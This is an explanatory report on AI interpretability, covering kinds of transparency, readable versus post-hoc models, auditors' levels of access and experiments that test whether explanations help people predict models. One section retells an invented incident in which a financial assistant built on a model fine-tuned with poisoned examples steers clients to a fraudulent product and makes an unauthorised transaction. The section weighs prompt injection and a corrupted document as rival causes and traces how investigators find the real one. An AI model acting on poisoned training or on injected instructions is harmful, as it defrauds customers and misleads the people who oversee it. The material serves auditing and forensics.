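# How well people can understand an AI system's internal workings, and what access to those workings changes

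## What it means to understand an AI system's decisions

Interpretability is the study of what trained AI models have learned and why they behave as they do. Banks, hospitals and courts use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment or bail, and companies now sell far larger ones that write text and computer code. Engineers design a training procedure that adjusts these large models until they perform well on examples, but nobody writes down the rules the models follow. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

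Auditors, regulators, researchers, developers' own staff and others who judge AI systems from evidence want to know more than that. This report calls them all *assessors*.

### Models, systems and the numbers inside them

A *model* is a formula or trained network that turns inputs into outputs. A *system* is the model plus everything around it, such as prompts (written instructions), retrieved documents, filters, tools and logs. The *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model computes. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers the model produces while processing a particular input. A *gradient* measures how much a small change in an input, an activation or a weight would change an output.

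A toy model for loan applications, Scorer A, is small enough to show all of these. It computes

score = 2 × income band − 3 × missed payments

and approves at 4 or more. An applicant with income band 5 and two missed payments scores 10 − 6 = 4 and gets the loan. The weights are 2 and −3. The activations for this applicant are 10 and −6. The gradient of the score with respect to missed payments is −3, so one more missed payment would bring the score down to 1 and lead to a refusal. The weights have gradients too: raising the income weight from 2 to 2.1 would give this applicant another half point. The wider system might include the form on which a clerk enters the missed payments, and a rule that sends borderline cases to a loan officer.

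A neural network does similar arithmetic on a much larger scale, in many layers, with nonlinear steps between them that prevent the whole from being reduced to one weighted sum. Anyone who has the model's file can print every weight. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, described the view inside as "vast matrices of billions of numbers" in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He also repeated his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that such systems are grown more than they are built.

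Researchers can see the numbers inside a network, but those numbers aren't labelled with what they mean. Each weight in Scorer A connects a named input to the result, whereas most weights in a network connect one unnamed intermediate number to another, and their effect depends on what the rest of the network does with the input. Single neurons (units that each produce one activation) are often hard to interpret too. Barez and colleagues give the example of an easily interpreted neuron that responds strongly to the word "blue" and little to anything else, and that can push the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its activation. Many real neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Amodei attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over combinations of neurons. Some of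 those concepts may have no human name.

How much of a system an assessor may see, from outputs alone up to every weight, is a separate question from how much of it the assessor can understand. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says that people call a model a black box either because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because a company keeps it private. Her example of a private model is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company released it. A network with public weights is the opposite case, because anyone can inspect it but it is too complicated to comprehend.

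### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Scorer A is simulatable because it takes only two multiplications, a subtraction and a comparison. *Decomposability* means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In Scorer A, 2 is the number of points per income band and −3 is the penalty per missed payment. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method. If a bank fits an ordinary linear model to its past loans, Lipton notes, mathematicians can prove that the fitting will reach a unique solution. But Rudin explains that finding the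 best whole-number weights, the kind Scorer A uses, is a computationally hard problem, and that rounding the weights of a fitted model tends to reduce accuracy. Someone who knows only Scorer A's finished formula can calculate its scores and interpret its parts, but can't tell why the penalty is 3.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the three senses, so that any simulatable model also counts as decomposable and algorithmically transparent. But it seems possible for a model to be simulatable without being decomposable. If Scorer A's inputs were renamed "feature 17" and "feature 32", a person could still do the sum without knowing what the inputs represent.

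Simulatability is the first property that models lose as they grow, and even simple types of model lose it. A version of Scorer A with 5,000 inputs would still be a linear formula, but nobody could hold it in mind. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network might be more transparent than an unwieldy example of any of them. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The whole tree may be enormous while the path for one applicant is short, so a person could follow a single decision without ever understanding the whole model.

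A model can remain decomposable as it grows, provided its inputs stay meaningful, but it loses this property when engineers give it anonymous or heavily processed features. Even with plain inputs, the meaning of a weight depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination can have a positive or a negative weight in a model of flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

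Ordinary neural networks are mostly not decomposable at the level of single weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. They had a language model write a short rule describing those places, then checked the rule on fresh text. The rules held up robustly for about 0.4% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Pythia-70m, a small conventional language model, and for 10% to 15% in two models whose developers had forced around 98% or 99% of the weights to zero during training. This is a modest standard, because a rule can pass by describing when a weight has an effect without explaining what the effect is for. The result is stronger evidence against using single weights as the unit of explanation than against decomposing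 networks at all, and researchers have looked for better units in combinations of activations.

Algorithmic transparency does not depend on size in the same way. Even for a large linear model, we can prove that training will converge. There is no such proof for deep networks. Their training methods work, but according to Lipton, nobody can guarantee beforehand that they will work on a new problem.

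### Understanding for whom, and of what

These three senses describe models, but it is people who understand. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) borrow a definition of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. On her account, a person understands a topic when they are committed to a connected body of information that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence, and lets them draw inferences, argue and perhaps act. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues add that the understanding must be enough for a given person to make a given decision.

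People want to understand an AI system's decisions for different purposes. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) observes that a developer may need to understand a failure to correct the fault behind it, whereas an operator may need to understand a limitation only well enough to avoid unsafe use. An applicant whom Scorer A turns down wants to know what would have changed the result, while a regulator wants to know how the formula treats whole groups of applicants. The person who understands a decision may not be the person who bears its consequences. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) distinguishes the doctor who uses a system's dose recommendation from the patient who takes the drug.

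Explanations also differ in scope. "Your two missed payments lowered your score by six points" explains one decision, while the formula explains all of them. Researchers call these local and global explanations. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) defines global interpretability as understanding how a trained model makes its predictions in general. With Scorer A, a local explanation carries over to the next applicant because a missed payment always lowers the score by three points. With a network, it may not carry over at all. Lipton warns that a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image to which an output is most sensitive, can look very different after a single pixel changes.

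Understanding a decision can also mean understanding either the model alone or the whole system in which it is used. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin calculates that if 1% of them are typed incorrectly, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error. Even perfect knowledge of the formula would not reveal these errors. The score also leaves out the seriousness of the current offence. Judges have to factor that in themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

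Nobody understands every part of a large system, so Barrett and colleagues allow for "warranted deference", where a decision-maker cannot reconstruct some part of a safety argument but knows what role it plays and has defensible grounds to trust the people who can. They want decision-makers to write down each such gap and state whether the decision depends on it. This is sensible, but they have designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding and not yet tried them on anyone.

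### Faithfulness and grasp

An explanation lets an assessor understand a model only if the explanation is *faithful* (it matches what the model computes) and the assessor grasps it. An explanation can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

Rudin uses COMPAS as an example of how an easily understood explanation may be false. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS scores with a simple linear model that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and it may depend on race only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. An explanation such as "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could match a model's outputs quite accurately and still misdescribe how the model computes them. The outputs might still be unfair, but the remedy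 would be different.

An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by being faithful but teaching the reader nothing, as a printout of all a network's weights would. Barrett and colleagues worry about a less obvious version. Safety documents are increasingly written with AI, and they may read coherently even though the officials who rely on them don't really understand the argument. Barrett and colleagues would check whether an official can reason from the account, explain it, predict how it would change in new circumstances, challenge it and revise it. Prediction is the easiest of these to test experimentally.

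An explanation can correctly predict how a system behaves and still have a misleading label. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an internal variable that is labelled "sports" but also encodes information about gender. An explanation might predict exactly how the output changes when someone turns the variable up or down, which the paper calls causal faithfulness. The label would still be incomplete, which the paper counts as a failure of semantic faithfulness. An assessor looking for sex discrimination would have accurate predictions of the variable's effects, but the label would not show that the variable encodes information about gender.

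### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

One way to get an explanation is to use a model that people can read directly. The alternative is a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the decision. A common form is *feature attribution*, which scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output.

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use readable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and its user cannot be sure which ones. When something goes wrong, people have to troubleshoot both the model and the explanation. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful,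 but a person must still understand it.

Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, calling it a myth for data that come as a table of meaningful features. Her best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. She also reports that in a project on electrical failures in New York City, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, while results improved significantly when people could read them and correct the data.

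Later studies of tabular data support her in part. Many of them report AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a readable model that broadly adds up one curve per input reached 0.8430, against 0.8440 for the best opaque model. The readable model scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the opaque model took about 19 minutes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a larger advantage for the opaque model, which reached 0.917 against 0.900 for the readable one.

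Findings in lending, Scorer A's field, are similarly divided. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a benchmark of 41 classifiers in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 AUC points. But in *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), researchers discarded more than 80% of the inputs and fitted readable models to the rest without losing accuracy. They used a black box to choose which inputs to keep, a use Rudin accepts.

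Differences between problems probably explain some of the disagreement. Additive models do worse when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). Scorer A, for instance, cannot count missed payments only against people on low incomes. Readable models can also take more work to build. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 datasets and found that those that search for the sparsest model took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts such drawbacks as less serious than the harm from a flawed model in a courtroom or a hospital.

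The strongest reply to Rudin concerns language, where evidence from tabular data does not settle the matter. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI with most weights held at zero. They could then trace how one model picks the closing quotation mark that matches the opening one, using 12 components and 9 connections. But such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the leading systems.

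Madsen and colleagues, whose company Guide Labs builds readable language models, report a much smaller penalty. Their Steerling-8B routes part of each prediction through named concepts, and its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power. Their guarantees cover specific questions, such as which input words and named concepts contributed to an output. They do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

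Lipton had already cautioned that a blanket demand for transparency could rule out any model able to match people on complex tasks, and that using simpler models to win doctors' trust might conflict with improving care. Rudin's proposed rule allows for this, since it would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions only where a readable model performs equally well. In a later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and her colleagues call for readable models "if possible". A lender can often find a readable model that performs as well as a black box, and should have to show that it tried. No readable model is as capable as a general-purpose language model, so anyone assessing one has to work with explanations that may not be faithful.

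## What each form of access lets an assessor see

An assessor's access limits how they can test an explanation of an AI system. With black-box access, they see the system's outputs and can check whether the explanation predicts them. With white-box access, they also have the weights and can check whether the explanation matches the computation. Grey-box access is anything between these two. With outside-the-box access, they have the development records and can look for the origin of a behaviour in the training data.

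### What the assessor has and can do

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out a scheme that later papers have built on. It includes what they call de facto white-box access, in which the assessor can run any analysis of the model's internals but cannot take the weights away.

| Form of access | What the assessor has | What the assessor can do |
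|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Send inputs, vary them and compare the outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities or activations | Query the system and read those numbers |
| De facto white-box | An interface to the whole model | Read and change activations, take gradients and fine-tune, all without copying the weights |
| White-box | The weights themselves | Everything above, and copy the model |
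| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Inspect how developers built and tested the system, and aim further tests better |

Scorer A, the toy loan model, approves anyone who scores at least 4. An assessor with black-box access can submit invented applications and find that an applicant in income band 5 passes with two missed payments and fails with three. Enough queries would map the line between approval and refusal, but they could not determine the weights, because a model with both weights and the pass mark doubled would approve the same people.

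If the bank also disclosed each score, an assessor who knew the formula was a weighted sum could work out the weights with three queries. The applicant with two missed payments scores 4. Raising their income by one band raises the score to 6, and adding a missed payment at the original income lowers it to 1, so the weights must be 2 for income and −3 for missed payments.

The nearest thing to this score in a language model is the probability it gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an assessor who has these probabilities can find out how often a model gets a question right without asking it again and again. But the probabilities also reveal something about how the model is built, as the scores do for Scorer A. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues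 (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an assessor could use them to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture.

For the applicant with three missed payments, Scorer A's activations are 10 and −9, so an assessor who can read them sees that the missed payments lowered the score by nine points. A network's activations are unlabelled, so interpreting them takes further techniques. An assessor who can also change activations can test whether the output depends on a particular one. Gradients make it easier to search for inputs that cause failures. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, can bring back abilities that the developer's safety training suppressed.

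To find out why Scorer A's penalty is 3, an assessor also needs the bank's development records. Some questions about language models likewise require information about their development, such as the training data. In a well-known demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-4 drew a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. Bucknall and colleagues observe that this is less impressive if the training data contained many such drawings, and an online forum has a thread of TikZ animals. Access to data also comes in degrees. An assessor who is only allowed to ask whether a dataset contains a given item can check for a copyrighted text, but can't explore the data for harmful material that nobody thought to ask about.

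What an assessor can learn also depends on which version of a system they can query. Someone who tests only the public product may not be able to tell whether a refusal comes from the model, its system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or deployer) or a filter in front of it. Charnock and colleagues therefore include some unusual privileges under black-box access, such as switching the filters off and querying a "helpful-only" version that never had safety training. An assessor with these privileges still sees only outputs, but learns much more about what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

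### The same labels for different evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the familiar names for a different purpose. They want to reconstruct incidents, so they ask what evidence an investigator can obtain. Their grey-box investigator has logs, prompts, retrieved documents and records of tool use, but no model internals. Companies that deploy somebody else's model are usually in this position. Their white-box investigator has the internals and the training data, which Casper and colleagues count as outside the box.

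Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, agree with them about training data. But their grey-box category includes the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and its logits, the raw scores from which it calculates output probabilities.

| Evidence or operation | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
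|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Not placed | Black-box | Grey-box | Not placed |
| Output probabilities or logits | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box | Not placed |
| Activations | Grey-box | Grey-box to read, white-box to change | White-box if complete | White-box |
| Fine-tuning | White-box | Grey-box with the assessor's own data, white-box with a custom training objective | Not placed | Not placed |
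| Logs, system prompts and other deployment records | Outside-the-box | Separate "model information" | Grey-box for samples of logs | Grey-box |
| Training data | Outside-the-box | Separate "model information" | White-box | White-box |

Two assessors could both truthfully report grey-box access yet share no evidence, if one had read activations and the other only logs and prompts. Even a single paper can use the label inconsistently. Casper and colleagues give activations as an example of grey-box information, but in their list of techniques, those that use activations require at least de facto white-box access. Charnock and colleagues also class reading activations as grey-box, but leave it out of the package of permissions they recommend under that name.

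Knowing who assessed a system doesn't establish what access they had. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists regulators as typically having grey-box or white-box access, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an outside regulator as their standard example of a black-box investigator. Both could be right, since a regulator with legal powers to demand documents has more access than one investigating an incident from a file of customer complaints.

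An assessment should state what its assessors saw. "Grey-box access" is much less useful than "we queried the released version with its filters off and read output probabilities, but saw neither activations nor training data". Brundage and colleagues come close to this in an appendix that lists some forty kinds of evidence instead of using colour labels, from routing rules and gradients to board minutes and staff interviews. Charnock and colleagues would add the time allowed, because an assessor with only a week may be unable to use deeper access.

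### A financial assistant that recommends a fraud

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident to show how much depends on the evidence. A financial advisory firm deploys an AI assistant built on an outside provider's language model. The assistant has a system prompt, a document store it retrieves information from, the history of each customer's dealings, and a tool that carries out transactions subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction.

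There are several possible causes. Someone may have poisoned the examples used to fine-tune the model, or corrupted a document in the store. An attacker may have hidden instructions in text the assistant read (prompt injection). An update from the provider may have changed the model, or the checks on the transaction tool may have been too weak.

The firm has the logs, prompts, stored documents, records of tool use and results of the policy checks. When it replays the case, the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the steering, and its records show that the policy checks ran as configured. This suggests that the document is not the complete explanation and makes it more likely that the model contributed, but the firm cannot look inside the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the firm's finding medium confidence, and even that depends on the firm having replayed the case on the right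 model. If the provider had updated the model in the meantime, a failure to reproduce the steering would be weak evidence about the document.

The provider has the weights and the fine-tuning data. It links the steering to poisoned examples using training-data attribution, methods that estimate which training examples contributed most to an output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate this as high confidence. They also warn that such methods give indicators, not automatic proof, because in large models they are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. The provider could strengthen its case by comparing the weights with those of a version known to be good. Its finding is also more credible because it goes against its own interest. If it had blamed the firm's documents instead, a regulator without access to the model would have had little means of checking.

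The regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm chooses to hand over. It builds a surrogate, a stand-in model that imitates the assistant's observed behaviour, and can show that the harmful advice was systematic. But it cannot tell whether the cause lay in the model or in what the model read, because a poisoned model and a sound model reading a poisoned document could recommend the same product in the same words. The regulator then learns that the provider has already updated the model, so tests of the live assistant may not apply to the old version. The regulator therefore has low confidence in its conclusion about the cause.

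These grades come from the story, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not yet evaluated their procedure on a set of real investigations. The ordering is still plausible here, because the fault lay in the fine-tuning data. If the cause had been a corrupted document, the firm would have been best placed to find it.

### The model and the workflow around it

The provider's finding explains why the assistant recommended the product, but not how the unauthorised transaction went through. If the policy checks ran as configured and still allowed the transaction, the configuration was probably at fault, and an assessor could not discover that by studying the weights.

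An investigator needs evidence from both companies to explain even a single recommendation. The original activations are almost certainly gone, because the hardware may overwrite them within or between requests. The provider can recompute them from the weights, but only if it has the text the model received, including the customer's history and any retrieved documents. That text may survive only in the firm's logs, if the firm kept them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assume that a white-box investigator can collect all this evidence, but a provider whose customers run their own document stores would need those customers to cooperate.

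Activations and the assembled input disappear quickly unless someone has arranged to record them. Weights and training data last much longer and are often the best evidence of where a fault came from, but they usually stay with the provider, and the people who first notice the harm are usually outside the provider.

Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for drawing a conclusion about the whole of a company's operations after examining only one part. An assessor may study exactly the model that a company has deployed and still miss a relaxed filter, a new tool or a rule that sends some users' questions to a different model. Parts that are safe on their own may also cause harm in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when other software splits a task into many small steps. An assessor who studies only the model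 can also overestimate the risk, since good controls may keep the risk low even when the model has worrying abilities.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of a company's well-controlled public product can overlook an internal version with broader permissions. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, adds in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. One of its examples is whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs.

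### Granting access without giving the model away

Developers have reason to refuse deep access, since weights are expensive to produce and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. De facto white-box access is meant to avoid the risk of theft by keeping the weights on the developer's servers. OpenAI's public interface for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 was a narrow early example that let customers change the model without receiving its weights.

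*NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a much more flexible system. A researcher writes an experiment on their own computer, such as one that reads or replaces certain activations. The software turns the experiment into a graph of operations and sends it to a server, which runs it on a hosted model. This works even for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. But anyone may download the hosted models' weights, so the system shows how remote analysis can work without showing how to protect a secret model.

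Protecting the model is harder because results can reveal what the interface hides. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights would probably reveal little, but the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. They suggest a process for ruling on a developer's objections to particular requests. They also describe an arrangement in which assessors develop tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to be run on the real ones.

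Another option is for assessors to work on site at the AI company. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 300 or more inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. They argue that with confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, auditors need not be more likely to leak information than employees, whom rivals regularly try to recruit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents. This would let them see much of the workflow as well as the model. Leaders of frontier AI companies committed to the idea in September 2026, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

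Assessors also have secrets to protect. If a developer sees the test questions, those questions may end up in the training data, accidentally or deliberately, making later scores less informative. Bucknall and colleagues give this as the reason OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the fully held-out one.

A *secure enclave* can protect both sides. It is a processor that encrypts what it holds in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it, and issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used one to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on unpublished prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. First, both parties check the fingerprint, upload their material in encrypted form and approve the code.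 Either side may hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out. The enclave then runs the test and releases the result to whichever party they have agreed on.

The trial fell short of this design in some respects. Some of the code went uninspected because rewriting Google's software to use only open components would have taken too much engineering. The outside evaluator, the nonprofit AVERI, knew this and accepted it. An enclave's guarantees depend on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against the user, but here the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and helped to verify the fingerprint. Although the enclave kept AVERI's prompts secret, AVERI saw only the model's outputs. The same method could in principle protect an analysis of activations, but the trial did not include one.

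In the story of the financial assistant, the regulator could not show that the model under examination was the one that gave the advice. Enclaves could help with this problem too. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that an enclave publish a signed record tying an audit result to the fingerprints of the model and the test. People who later use the model inside an enclave would receive evidence linking its response to their prompt, the model and its audit result. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want such records to cover the configuration and the state of the document store too. Without those, the regulator might not know which documents the model had used, even after confirming that it was the right model.

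## Testing understanding by asking people to predict the system

An assessor can have all of a system's weights and training records and still not understand it. Researchers test understanding by giving people a task, most often predicting what the system will do.

### Three kinds of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations of explanations by who takes part and what they do.

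In *application-grounded* evaluation, experts do the real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with the help of a model and its explanations, while researchers count the errors the doctors catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such experiments to include explanations written by people as a baseline. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence that an explanation is useful, but experts' time is expensive.

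*Human-grounded* evaluation replaces the real task with a simpler one that lay people can do, such as picking the better of two explanations or predicting a model's output. Researchers can recruit more people this way and control how hard the task is, but an explanation that helps with the simple task may not help a doctor with the real one.

In *functionally-grounded* evaluation, a program computes a score without involving people, such as how few inputs a model uses or how closely an explanation matches the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly where earlier experiments with people have validated the kind of model or score, but researchers often skip those experiments. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) gives the example of explanations that tell people what to change to get a different decision. Developers often try to minimize the number of changes, but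 the resulting advice may be impractical or unpersuasive.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and predicts the system's output. The prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the system is wrong. For example, someone who knows Scorer A's formula and is given an applicant in income band 4 with one missed payment should calculate 8 − 3 = 5 and predict "approved".

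In *counterfactual simulation*, a person sees an input and the system's output, then predicts what the system will do when the input changes. For example, they might see that Scorer A approves an applicant in band 5 with two missed payments, and have to work out that a third would lead to a refusal. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally had people find a change that would produce a given output, and *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a version of that task. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) showed people an altered input and asked for the new output, which is easier to do on a large scale. Researchers now use the same test on language models' explanations of their own answers, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026).

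People can often predict a system fairly well without any explanation, so the quantity of interest is a difference:

gain = prediction accuracy with the explanation − prediction accuracy without it

One of Hase and Bansal's tests used a neural network that guessed from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing explanations, students predicted the network's answer correctly 70.7% of the time. With the most helpful type of explanation, they reached about 82%. The explanation added only about 11 points, so the 82% figure alone would greatly overstate how informative it was.

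Knowledge of the subject can also inflate the scores. The network classified 83% of the records correctly, so a person who knew everyone's income could predict its answers with 83% accuracy without knowing anything about how it worked. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test items on which the network was right only half the time, so that anyone who gave the true answer would score 50%.

An explanation can also reveal the answer. LIME, the method that helped most on the census records, approximates a model near one input with a short weighted sum, and its display includes the predicted output. People who see that display for the input they are being tested on can copy the answer. Hase and Bansal prevented this in the forward test by explaining only the practice examples. In the counterfactual test, they explained the original input and asked about the altered one. They found three earlier studies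 that had used the same items for explanation and prediction.

### Two earlier experiments

Hase and Bansal tested five types of explanation on 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and again predicted the network's output for the same new inputs.

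Across the two tests combined, LIME was the only method that clearly improved people's predictions on either dataset, raising accuracy by 11.3 points on the census records. On short film reviews, the changes ranged from −1.9 to 3.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Showing a similar known case raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test. Combining several explanations in one display raised accuracy by 0.3 points on the census records, though students rated it among the best.

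In one example, the network had judged a review positive. A method called Anchor, which looks for a rule under which the network will very probably give the same answer, produced the rule that the review contains the word "bittersweet". When that word was replaced with "teary", the network called the review negative. The rule did not help students predict this change because it covered only reviews containing "bittersweet".

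These results are weak evidence for any single method. The 95% interval for LIME's gain runs from about 2 to 20 points, and among twenty comparisons we should expect about one to pass the usual significance test by chance. No group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the examples a second time. That effect was probably small, because several methods produced no improvement.

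Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four much larger experiments, with 3,800 people in total, to test whether seeing a model's workings helps people understand and use it. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Within each group, some saw the model's weights and others did not. For ordinary apartments, all the versions gave the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

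In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions best, but those who saw the weights of the eight-input model guessed worse than people who saw no weights. Lipton warned that a linear model becomes harder to simulate as it grows, and this seems to apply at eight inputs, at least for lay people in a short online task.

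Seeing the weights also made it harder for people to catch a serious mistake. The researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment at $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this price than people who could not. Those with the two-input model estimated $1.48 million on average.

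The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they saw the model. In the fourth, it returned only for people who saw no warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the first two experiments, people who had correctly guessed the model's high price may also have stuck to their guess.

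Rudin's case for readable models relies partly on people finding faults in them. The apartment experiments are evidence that people don't do this automatically, but the participants were lay people who spent only a short time with the model. An engineer checking the weights for faults might well have questioned $350,000 for a third bathroom.

### How correct an explanation has to be

A functionally-grounded score usually measures faithfulness, and developers compete to improve it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people benefit from more faithful explanations. Nobody knows exactly how faithful an explanation of a real network is, so they simulated an AI whose rule they had chosen.

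Each input was a jagged line of 200 points. The researchers had added a peak somewhere in the line, which made it Class A, or a valley, which made it Class B. The added shape was 30 points long and hard to distinguish from the random peaks and valleys around it. A heatmap, drawn to look like a feature attribution, highlighted the part of the line that decided the class. It showed people where to look, but not whether the shape there was a peak or a valley.

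Baer and colleagues made explanations less correct by sliding the highlight sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the part that decided the AI's answer. They randomly assigned 200 people to one of these three levels or to fully correct heatmaps. Each person predicted the AI's answer for 20 training lines, seeing the true answer after each, and then for 20 test lines without feedback. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time on average.

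| Correctness of explanations | Participants | Average accuracy in the test | Named the right rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower with 70% correct explanations than with fully correct ones, and 16.5 points lower with 55%. Baer and colleagues detected no drop between 70% and 55%, and could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. They interpret this as a threshold between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make little difference.

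The results don't show where the threshold lies. The difference between 100% and 85% correct explanations was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from a drop of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Scores may have leveled off at the bottom because people with 70% correct explanations already scored close to chance and had little room to get worse.

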